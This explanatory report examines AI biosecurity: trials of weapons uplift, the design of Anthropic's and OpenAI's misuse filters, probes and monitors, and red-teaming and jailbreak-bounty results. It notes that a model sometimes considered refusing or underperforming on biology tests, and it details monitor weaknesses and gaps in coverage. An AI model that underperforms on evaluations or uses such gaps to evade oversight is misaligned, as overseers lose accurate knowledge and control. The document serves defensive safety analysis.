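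The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two trials and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is the most likely interpretation, but the trials had different participants, tasks and definitions of success, so the difference between 4.16 and 1.4 does not measure how much more the models help with digital analysis.

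Even a good test can miss an ability if the model does not show it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5 trained not to refuse, but on a small share of the biology tasks, even this version sometimes considered refusing or underperforming. Anthropic thinks this made no significant difference to its conclusions.

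### What specialists concluded about the strongest models

Anthropic did not repeat its planning trial for Opus 4.6. It now reserves these expensive trials for weaker models, where the result could decide which protections apply. It assumes that any model at least as capable as Opus 4 needs the stronger protections. For the newest models, it relies more on the opinions of specialists who have spent hours or days with them.

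These opinions have been consistent on known weapons. After three days with Opus 4, Deloitte's specialists thought it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the work but still made errors that would cause many attackers to fail. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 might save experts time, and found signs that it could combine knowledge from several fields in ways that mattered for weapons. Anthropic still could not say with full confidence that the model belonged at CB-1.

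The evidence on novel weapons changed more between February and June 2026. In February, Anthropic had the results of a trial in which people with doctorates used a model to plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Their plans contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic treated an average of 1.8 or more as a sign that a model was not yet at the higher level. Yet Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on questions about creative biological engineering, where people with doctorates scored 0.14. Anthropic called the questions a weak signal because it did not know what score would indicate danger. Specialists who spent two days with the model found it fast and broadly knowledgeable, but overconfident and poor at telling its good ideas from its bad ones.

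By June, the strongest evidence that a model might be near CB-2 came from a peaceful exercise. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, and asked them to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, including two of the world's leading experts on the organism concerned, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat every specialist pair on both scientific quality and feasibility. The pairs took 16 hours to do work that independent graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

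CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace a rare specialist, and here the specialists' years of experience seemed to give them no advantage. But a comparison of only three pairs on each side could have missed a real advantage by chance. Every pair used the model, so the graders could only guess how much time it saved. The biologists were also designing a defence for a crop, on paper, which may be easier or harder than designing a weapon.

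But Anthropic also reported that the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes, both of which matter in a project that goes beyond published science. In the parallel tests on chemical weapons, specialists caught the model making arithmetic errors and stating invented quantities as confidently as ones it had looked up. The only way to tell them apart was to recalculate them, which beginners often lack the training to do. This may be why the chemists found that the model helped users more when they already knew more.

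Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, expects the same pattern in biology. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays an article in The Guardian, reports her saying that AI amplifies the expertise people already have and does not remove the need for it. If she is right, trials with novices test for the effect where it is smallest. GovAI has called for new kinds of trial for experts, which will be much harder to design.

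Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 in May leaves it open to the charge of having raised the threshold. Under the new wording, the help that Mythos 5 could give a capable team counts for less, and the crop exercise becomes the main evidence that the model might meet the threshold. Anthropic can partly defend the change as writing down what it had always meant, because *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on the Mythos Preview system card, took even the earlier wording to require a model that works at the level of a world-leading expert. But the earlier wording was less strict as written, and Anthropic changed it when its evidence was becoming harder to dismiss.

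Some specialists think chatbots are not the main concern. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy told the *New York Times* that models such as Claude have a relatively limited net effect on present biosecurity risk, according to a Greek-language report by enikos.gr. He thinks this could change as developers improve models designed specifically for biological research, some of which can already generate genomes for viable viruses that do not exist in nature.

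Chatbots and specialised biological tools are becoming harder to separate, because a chatbot that can run software (an "agent") can also operate the tools. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents can take the first steps in using them, which could lower the expertise a user needs. They recommend testing whether agents can also complete design work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that experts can use agents to try out many more designs than before. Tests of a chatbot alone may therefore underestimate what an expert with an agent can do.

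### The dispute over hands-on skill

Much of the disagreement about novices is about why so few of them succeeded in the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues suggest that written advice teaches some of the skills poorly. Participants with and without access to models rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a sample or what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, those with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

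*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for SecureBio, objects that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher and in weeks without one. By its estimates, learning to follow a long procedure in the right order, or to recognise a common fault, takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. It argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and that these are common, since American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

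The trial supports part of this argument. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices with only the internet managed it. But hardly anyone completed all three central tasks, even with eight weeks and unlimited attempts. The whole argument also depends on the claim that basic skills are enough for the simplest route, which outsiders have to take largely on trust because the details that would prove it are too dangerous to publish.

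*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, offered a different explanation, that the models had given bad advice. It re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having asked for the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made poor lab technique look like the main obstacle.

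Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Others had the right pieces but used the wrong method. By the new count, only 29 people had started their last attempt with a combination that could have worked. Twelve of them, or 41%, succeeded, which is about twice the earlier rate. Hong and colleagues had themselves noticed that the models often gave wrong answers in this task. Completing it was the only one of 22 steps where the model group did not do better.

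The 41% is probably too high for novices in general. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose the right pieces and method may also have been more careful at the bench, and that the others might have failed there even with good advice. Their recount also covers only one of the three central tasks. It does show that the trial cannot prove that the barrier would remain however good the advice, because the participants often did not get good advice.

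Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held the novices back, and that they handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect a new trial to find more uplift. This seems likely for work done at a computer, but the manual work is as difficult as before, and nobody has yet measured how much a beginner would benefit from better advice on it.

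A new trial would also need different participants. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The novice in CB-1 may have a science degree, and some science graduates have spent months in teaching laboratories. They would already have some of the manual skill and would need the model mainly for knowledge and troubleshooting, where it is strongest. A result from beginners could therefore understate the uplift for some of the people the threshold is meant to cover.

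## How the filters and misuse detection work

Suppose a graduate student asks a chatbot why her cell cultures keep dying. Biologists often ask this, but a person trying to produce a virus might need the same advice. The chatbot's developer has trained the model to limit what it says on such subjects. Separate software scores the request for risk, then scores the answer as the model writes it, and can cut the answer off. Other software or a human reviewer may check the conversation later, and the company can close the account if it finds an attempt to make a weapon.

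Anthropic and OpenAI both combine several layers of this kind because none is reliable by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The comparison works only if the layers fail for different reasons. Two layers that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are unrelated, but one in ten if they miss the same attacks.

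### Training the model to refuse

The oldest layer is the model's training. The developer gives the model many risky requests and rewards answers that follow company policy, until the model declines some requests and answers others only in outline. OpenAI bases this training on a written classification of biological content. Its main categories are outright help with weapons, high-risk dual-use biology and low-risk dual-use biology. High-risk content is practical help with designing, changing, growing or deploying an agent that can reproduce itself. Low-risk content is general explanation that would not enable anyone to start laboratory work. ChatGPT agent's rule against detailed instructions applies to the high-risk category.

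The student's question could belong to either of the dual-use categories, depending on what she is growing and how much detail she wants.

A basic weakness of this layer is that the model an attacker is trying to persuade also decides whether to help. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that many highly effective universal jailbreaks were publicly known and could get around the refusals of most current models, unless classifiers also protected those models. OpenAI reported that training alone led ChatGPT agent to respond safely about 88% of the time on a set of difficult prompts from testers with relevant doctorates. OpenAI relied on its other protections for the rest.

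### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are language models separate from the chatbot. An attacker therefore has to get past both the classifiers and the chatbot's training, and still get an answer accurate enough to use.

Anthropic starts by writing a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifiers should block and allow. In an example about chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues allow explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines, but forbid acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the allowed list, a classifier could learn to treat any mention of chemistry as suspicious and block many harmless questions. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used three groups: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that might be permissible but were relevant to the weapons it was worried about.

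Anthropic then uses a language model to turn the list into training examples. A version of the model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse writes requests for every category, then answers them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Software then translates and rewords the examples and adds imitation jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms. Anthropic also includes many harmless requests and answers, which it collected from contractors instead of its users. Because the examples are artificial, Anthropic can respond to a new danger by editing the list, generating new examples and retraining.

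The original design has two classifiers. The first reads the request before the model answers. If the request passes, the model begins to write. After every token, which is a word or part of a word, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate rises above a cut-off, the system blocks the rest of the answer.

Checking token by token lets users read an answer as the model writes it, instead of waiting for a check of the finished text. It also makes the classifier's task harder, because it has to assess an answer from its opening, and the system cannot take back words the user has already read. The classifier needs to stop an answer before the dangerous part, but if it stops every answer whose opening might lead to dangerous content, it will interrupt a lot of ordinary science.

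The software around a classifier also has to work. In one round of testing, a participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a programming error that let the system show up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful content. A classifier also can't screen traffic that never reaches it. Constantin reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

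The main drawbacks of the early system were the extra computing power it needed and its false positives. Sharma and colleagues trained an improved version to block information about chemical weapons. It increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points.

### The cheaper version of 2026

The original pair of classifiers could also miss harmful answers that look harmless without the request, because the classifier that checked answers had no access to the requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the request first and then judges each part of the answer in the context of the whole conversation. This version was harder to get around but cost 50% more to run.

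To use less compute, Anthropic put a quicker, lighter check in front of the stronger classifier. The lighter check screens every exchange and passes any it flags to the stronger classifier. A flag never directly causes a refusal, so Anthropic can make the lighter check very sensitive. In the first system of this kind, about 10% of traffic went on to the stronger classifier.

The quick check now accounted for most of the computation, about 77% of the total, because it was still a separate language model that had to process everything. Anthropic replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula that uses calculations the chatbot has already made. For each token, a language model produces a large set of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate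 the difference with Google's open-weight Gemma models. A probe on one of them would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

A formula this simple can easily react to a single odd word, so the probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens. It uses a 16-token window in training and a running average in live use, so that only a stretch of suspicious text triggers it.

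Training the probe was also difficult because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every point. Two exchanges might begin with the same harmless explanation, and only one might then become dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Anthropic's method gives most weight to the points where the probe is most confident of harm. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless in both cases, but training penalizes it heavily for a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. This reflects live use, where one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

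In the finished system, the probe watches every exchange. If its score passes a cut-off, a stronger classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange as well. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic keeps the probe's score in the final decision because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The probe uses the chatbot's internal calculations, while the classifier uses the text. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores matched the classifier's less closely than two ordinary classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone, but the probe by itself flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

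In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a "shadow" trial, in which a new system runs alongside the live one without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges sent to the classifier.

| Design | Computing cost (original pair = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
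|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The table, from Cunningham and colleagues, shows that most of the progress was in cost. The final system has a slightly higher refusal rate than the two designs before it. Lower cost still matters for safety, because a company is more likely to run an inexpensive filter on every model and conversation.

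### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI also uses a quick check followed by a stronger one, but its quick check has an easier task. A fast classifier checks only whether text is about biology. If it is, the text goes to a reasoning monitor, a language model that reasons before giving a result. The monitor identifies which category of OpenAI's biological policy, if any, an answer belongs to, and therefore whether the user may see it.

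The two companies' systems would probably handle the question from the student with the dying cells differently. OpenAI's topic classifier should recognise it as biology and send it to the monitor, however innocent it is. Anthropic's probe would send it on only if something about the exchange looked harmful. To avoid the closer check in OpenAI's system, an attacker would have to hide the whole subject, which is harder than making a dangerous question look innocent. The disadvantage is that the expensive monitor has to examine a lot of ordinary biology.

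For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI ran these checks on the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and the final answer in each turn of a conversation. Tool use needs to be checked because an agent can look things up and run software, so risky material may appear in the middle of a task, before the agent has written an answer.

In addition to the automatic checks, OpenAI reviews accounts. Software looks for users who seem to be seeking help with a biological weapon, and specialists in biological threats review the cases and can ban the users. OpenAI also tries to stop banned users from returning under new accounts. A weapons project would probably take months, so reviewers have time to notice a pattern even if the automatic checks miss some answers.

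Accounts are harder to review when people reach the model through another company's product, because one developer's account may carry questions from thousands of users whom OpenAI cannot tell apart. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a label that developers can attach to each user, which lets OpenAI block one user without shutting down the whole product. If OpenAI sees repeated requests for dangerous biology from a developer's product, it recommends using the label and may cut off a developer who declines. For users it has already flagged, OpenAI may hold back the entire answer until the monitor has checked it, so that they cannot read part of an answer before the monitor blocks it. Under some business contracts, OpenAI does not keep customers' conversations. It still screens the answers for biological and chemical risks, but it has fewer records to review if a problem is discovered later.

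### Where to set the cut-off

A classifier produces a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before the system acts. For a given classifier, lowering this cut-off catches more dangerous exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones.

OpenAI set the cut-off of its topic classifier so that recall, the share of biology content it catches, would be at least 95%. In tests on text resembling real traffic, the classifier caught 96% of the biology content, and its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was about 74%. Incorrect flags only give the monitor extra work, but the missed 4% is more serious because the monitor never examines it, which leaves only the model's own training to prevent a harmful answer.

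On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous or high-risk content, and about 65% of its flags were correct. OpenAI says it favoured recall and accepted that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

To compare classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set each one to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through. This makes the comparison fair and fixes the inconvenience to ordinary users in advance. But, as with the early figures for Fable 5, a low overall refusal rate can hide a much higher one among biologists.

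A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such an attempt. When Fable 5 launched in June, its filter had a wide safety margin, a zone of requests that Anthropic blocked even though they were very probably harmless. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the new version blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. Anthropic also checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. The improvement came partly from better distinguishing such research from health questions and schoolwork, and partly from narrowing the safety margin.

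### Fallback to a weaker model

If the filter on Fable 5 flagged the student's question, the fallback model would still advise her about her cells, though perhaps less expertly. A person planning a weapon would get only the help that the weaker model can give and does not refuse to give.

Fallback makes false positives less disruptive, so a company can accept more of them. A chatbot would be useless for doctors, students and worried patients if its filter refused nearly all biology questions, but having a good but older model answer them is only an inconvenience. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release of Fable 5 by weeks or months.

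The protection depends on the fallback model being much less dangerous than the one it replaces. Anthropic used Opus 4.8 as the fallback in June and Opus 5 by August, so blocked requests were soon going to a newer model. If companies keep upgrading the fallback model, it may become capable enough to help with a weapon, and protection will then depend on its own filters. Fallback also doesn't protect against dangerous requests that the filter doesn't flag, which the stronger model answers as usual.

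### Why nearly all blocked requests are harmless

Attempts to make biological weapons are extremely rare compared with the number of conversations people have with chatbots, so most of a filter's alarms can be false even if the filter is very accurate.

Suppose a company handles 100 million exchanges, 10 of which are dangerous, and its filter catches 90% of dangerous exchanges and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. The filter will block 9 dangerous exchanges and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 11,000 blocked exchanges is dangerous. If a second, more careful check then clears 99% of the blocked harmless exchanges and keeps all the dangerous ones blocked, about 1,000 harmless exchanges will remain blocked along with the 9 dangerous ones.

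| Invented example | Dangerous exchanges | Harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10 | 99,999,990 |
| Blocked by the filter | 9 | about 100,000 |
| Still blocked after the second check | 9 | about 1,000 |

After the second check, about one in 112 of the remaining exchanges is dangerous. That share is a hundred times higher than before the check, but an investigator who opened one of these cases at random would still almost certainly find an innocent person. For half of the filter's blocks to be correct without a second check, it could wrongly block only one in 11 million harmless exchanges.

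Unlike the one in the example, a real second check would probably clear some of the dangerous exchanges by mistake. With a 90% detection rate, it would catch about 8 of the 9 that reached it. It would also clear far fewer than 99% of the harmless exchanges if it tended to make the same mistakes as the filter, so it helps to combine checks that work in different ways.

Human review is practical only at the end of such a process. If a specialist needs ten minutes for each exchange (another invented figure), reviewing 1,000 exchanges would take one person about four weeks of work, and reviewing the 100,000 that the filter blocked would take about eight years. A company can therefore let software decide whether to block an answer, since wrongly blocking one does the user little harm, and reserve human review for decisions with more serious consequences, such as banning someone or calling the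 police.

Reviewers can also look at accounts instead of single exchanges. If the 10 dangerous exchanges all come from one account, its nine flags are much easier to notice than nine flags spread across nine accounts. But this works best against clumsy attackers. Someone with a reliable universal jailbreak may get all 10 answers without raising a flag, because whatever gets past the filter once will probably get past it again. False positives are also concentrated in certain accounts, so a virologist who uses a chatbot every day might have more flags than any attacker.

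### Telling good intentions from bad

Better accuracy cannot remove the problem behind the virologist's flags. A classifier can recognise what an exchange is about, but the same exchange may be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. Anthropic's examples of beneficial research that overlaps with dangerous work include vaccines and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from research on the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure collapse. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know about this overlap and can present dangerous work as ordinary research.

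Both companies respond by mostly judging the content rather than the person. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as is safe without guessing at motives, so a vaccine researcher and an attacker who send the same question get the same limited answer. To treat them differently, the company needs information from outside the conversation, such as proof of where a person works. Companies rely on such information when they grant exemptions to vetted users.

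A user's affiliation does not settle whether a use is legitimate either. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That is a judgement about what the work makes possible, and it does not prove what the scientists intended.

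### Checks after the conversation

A filter running during a conversation has to be fast and cheap, because the user is waiting and the company pays for every check. Offline monitoring has neither constraint, so it can use a larger model and read the whole conversation. It cannot take back an answer the user already has, but it can alert the company to a project that is still under way.

In May 2025, Anthropic described offline monitoring as an important backstop. It was supposed to show how often people got past the live classifiers, reveal the jailbreaks they used, and measure false positives. By February 2026, Anthropic had "de-emphasized" it because the results were not "actionable enough to prioritize". Anthropic gave no further explanation in public. One possible reason is that misuse is rare, so operators would have to review thousands of alarms, nearly all of them false, to find the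 few they could act on.

Without much offline monitoring, Anthropic depended more on other people to tell it when the classifiers had failed. It said in the same report that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak, but this is weaker evidence if the company was not looking closely at its own traffic. A jailbreak that one person found and kept secret could have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic has since returned to offline checks in a cheaper form. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes self-assessment, a system running since June 2026 and available on every Claude model from Fable 5 onwards. After each response, the model writes a short note that the user does not see. The note can record whether the conversation may involve harmful activity, what kind, how urgent it is and whether the model refused. The system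 picks out conversations for later review but does not block anything, and it covers other kinds of harm as well as weapons.

Anthropic reports that self-assessment on Fable 5 finds 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate. These percentages measure agreement with the other classifier, so they leave out harmful conversations that both systems miss. If the 1% rate applies to all harmless conversations, 100 million of them would produce a million false flags. Reviewers could not read that many, so the priority ratings are essential.

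Self-assessment also lacks some of the independence that makes layers useful, because the same model answers the question and then judges the conversation. If an attacker has misled the model about the purpose of the request, its note may be misleading too. Anthropic acknowledges that the system can miss harmful activity, especially when a user deliberately tries to avoid detection.

### Finding and repairing jailbreaks

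Companies also look for jailbreaks outside their own traffic. Anthropic pays specialist firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. A stolen key is particularly dangerous if it belongs to an organisation that Anthropic has exempted from some of the filters, because the thief would not need a jailbreak to get past them.

Anthropic also runs a bug bounty, which pays researchers for reporting weaknesses. Approved participants get free access to a test version of a model and eight harmful biological questions that the classifiers should block. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and smaller sums for partial ones, which keeps people taking part even if they rarely find a universal one. From May 2025 to February 2026, an average of more than 100 participants were active each month. Anthropic can see everything they try and use it to train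 the classifiers.

When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it decides how urgently to fix it by considering whether the method is public, how many questions it works for, how good the resulting answers are, how much the fix would cost and how much it would inconvenience ordinary users. One kind of fix needs only a few examples of the attack. A language model writes many variations on them, and Anthropic trains a classifier to block the whole family. Before making a major change to the classifiers, Anthropic generally runs a separate bug bounty on the new version, because a fix can create new weaknesses.

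OpenAI follows a similar routine. A dedicated team first confirms that it can reproduce a reported jailbreak and that the monitors missed it. The team then patches the automated checks, updates the policy and the safety tests, and decides whether the model needs retraining. Changing a filter is usually quicker, since the company can retrain a small classifier without changing the chatbot.

According to Anthropic, training on variations of an attack makes similar attacks much less likely to succeed but protects less against other kinds. An attacker with an unfamiliar method can therefore keep using it until someone reports it or a monitor detects it.

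## What tests and attacks have shown about the filters

Companies estimate how hard it is to find a new jailbreak by asking people to look for one. This practice, called red-teaming, has produced most of the public evidence about how well the filters work. Skilled testers have needed hours or days to find a universal jailbreak for a filtered model, but they have kept finding them.

### Anthropic's first trials

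In the first large trial, which Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025, Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to attack a prototype of its classifiers. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. No participant got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives, and none got more than six answers with about the same detail.

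Participants still extracted some harmful information, and the prototype refused far more requests than Anthropic's later versions because the researchers had put robustness first. They then trained a lighter version to block information about chemical weapons and tested it automatically. It refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that were not in its training data, while the same model without classifiers refused 14%. Sharma and colleagues reported modest increases in refusals and computing power for this lighter version, but the thousands of hours of failed human attacks were against the prototype. So as of January 2025, nobody had shown that one system could be that hard for people to defeat while adding so few refusals and so little computing power. The system that Cunningham and colleagues described a year later needed much less additional computing power than the lighter version.

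Anthropic opened its classifiers for chemical weapons to a public challenge in February 2025, this time with eight questions. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four went on to answer all eight, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Anthropic estimates that these four spent at least 33 hours each, and 50 hours on average.

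These attackers had an automatic grader to score their answers, which a criminal would lack. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback. Someone without a grader would have had trouble telling a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Even after getting seven answers, nobody got the eighth in less than three hours of active work, so a method that worked on several questions did not immediately work on the rest.

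The jailbroken answers that passed were usually poorer than an unprotected model's. Anthropic's average scores for the eight questions add up to 38.7 points for the jailbreaks, which is 69% of the unprotected model's total of about 56. The jailbreaks scored slightly higher on one question. However, participants moved on as soon as they reached the passing score, so some of the gap is due to their stopping there rather than to the limits of what they could do.

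### Tests of the filters on Claude Opus 4

Neither trial tested the classifiers that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Those were smaller, and Anthropic wanted them to block fewer harmless requests. It acknowledged that these differences might make them easier to defeat. Before the launch, it ran automated tests on them using several sets of questions and attacks.

| Test material | Share blocked |
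|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions that stand in for weapons knowledge | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| Material from one of Anthropic's own trials of attack planning | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions, disguised with known jailbreaks (about 10,000 attempts) | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks from earlier bounty testing | 98.3% |

The two lowest figures are not failures, because the question sets behind them exclude some of the most dangerous material. A filter that blocked every question in them would also block a good deal of legitimate biology.

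The last row shows the earlier system, which had withstood thousands of hours of attack. It blocked 93.1% of the same attacks, so the released system let through about a quarter as many as the earlier one did. This is fair evidence that Anthropic had not weakened its protection by making the classifiers smaller. But all these attacks were old, and people change their methods when they face a new filter.

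A filter that blocks 99.7% of attempts still lets through about 30 in 10,000. Those 30 matter because an attacker who finds one that works can use it again, whereas 30 random mistakes by ordinary users would hardly matter.

### How much a jailbreak helps a novice

A jailbreak may get past the filters but produce answers too vague or unreliable to use. Anthropic tested this with 24 people who had scientific or technical training but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours, spread over two or three days, to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a protected model and a tool that ran a jailbreak developed by an expert.

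People using the jailbreak did no better than those with only the internet, while people using the unprotected model did significantly better than both groups. This suggests that a jailbreak can remove most of the uplift a model provides, even when it gets the model to answer.

However, the trial had only eight people per group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. The jailbreak group had technical trouble at first, so Anthropic gave them an extra day and confirmed that they could get relevant answers from the tool. Anthropic also warns that other jailbreaks may not degrade a model's answers as much. The result is a reason to measure how useful the answers from each new jailbreak are, because counting jailbreaks gives a nearly useless one the same weight as a fully effective one.

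Developers and governments have no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, as Anthropic pointed out in a proposal about cybersecurity jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5. When two organisations each report finding "a universal jailbreak", they may mean methods that differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker.

### The standing bounty and the repairs

Anthropic has kept paying outsiders to attack its biological filters since it launched Opus 4. In May 2025 it offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. It calculated that a skilled person who needed about 50 hours to earn the top reward would make $520 an hour. It later raised the maximum to $45,000, which comes to $900 an hour on the same assumption. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, and software judges how informative their answers are.

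In February 2026, Anthropic still knew of no public universal jailbreak. This was better than its forecast that a highly effective one would be publicly available on 10–20% of days or fewer. The firms it pays to search private forums had not found one either, but Anthropic could not tell whether none existed or the firms had not gained access to the right forums.

Bounty participants and other outside testers found universal jailbreaks. In Anthropic's limited testing, most of these appeared to make the model's answers worse, sometimes substantially. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent one and was working on that. Many of the jailbreaks exploited overlapping weaknesses, so Anthropic thought that fixing one might also stop others that nobody had reported.

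The repairs took longer than Anthropic had hoped. In May 2025, it had expected that adjusting the classifiers would often take one to ten days, and that fixing a more basic weakness exposed by an attack would take weeks or months. It had tested the faster method by dividing about 16,000 red-teaming prompts into an earlier and a later half and training a classifier on variations of the earlier attacks. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though putting it into service could add days.

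In the same trial, a quick repair caused the classifier to wrongly block 21.5% of a set of difficult but harmless biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought that more training on harmless advanced biology could reverse much of this increase.

Anthropic did not publish how long the real repairs took or explain the delay. Retraining a classifier takes less than an hour, so the time probably went into other work, such as understanding an attack, keeping false positives down or designing a defence against a new kind of method. The test of fast repair also used attacks collected in one programme. Later attempts probably resembled earlier ones, which may have made the method look more effective than it is. A slow repair matters most to the overall risk if someone else finds the same jailbreak before the repair is finished.

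### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested the filters with much more access than bounty participants get. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave these government red-teamers the classifiers' scores. With the scores, a tester can tell whether a change brought the attack closer to success, while an ordinary user learns only whether the filter blocked a request. The company and the testers were in daily contact during critical phases. Anthropic found that longer collaborations uncovered more complex weaknesses than a single test could.

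According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began testing the company's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let them read the reasoning of the model that monitors answers. OpenAI switched off some protections so that the testers could attack the others separately, and it disabled the system that bans accounts.

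UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Other testing campaigns took more than 5,000 hours. OpenAI fixed some weaknesses in its software and others in how it enforced its rules, and retrained some classifiers. Better classifiers would not have fixed several of the problems, because they came from how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material pass undetected.

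UK AISI concluded that the full set of protections had become substantially stronger. Near the end of the exercise, it needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts triggered many flags. OpenAI infers that monitoring would probably have detected a real attacker who tried the same thing, and that a ban would eventually have followed. That is plausible, but the exercise did not test it because bans were turned off. An attacker might last longer by spreading the work over many accounts, and might find a working jailbreak before being banned.

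OpenAI's work with CAISI on ChatGPT agent that July concerned computer security, so its results are not direct evidence about the biological filters. But they show that a short test can make exploitable weaknesses look harmless. CAISI found two weaknesses and at first thought that nobody could exploit them. After more analysis, it built an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

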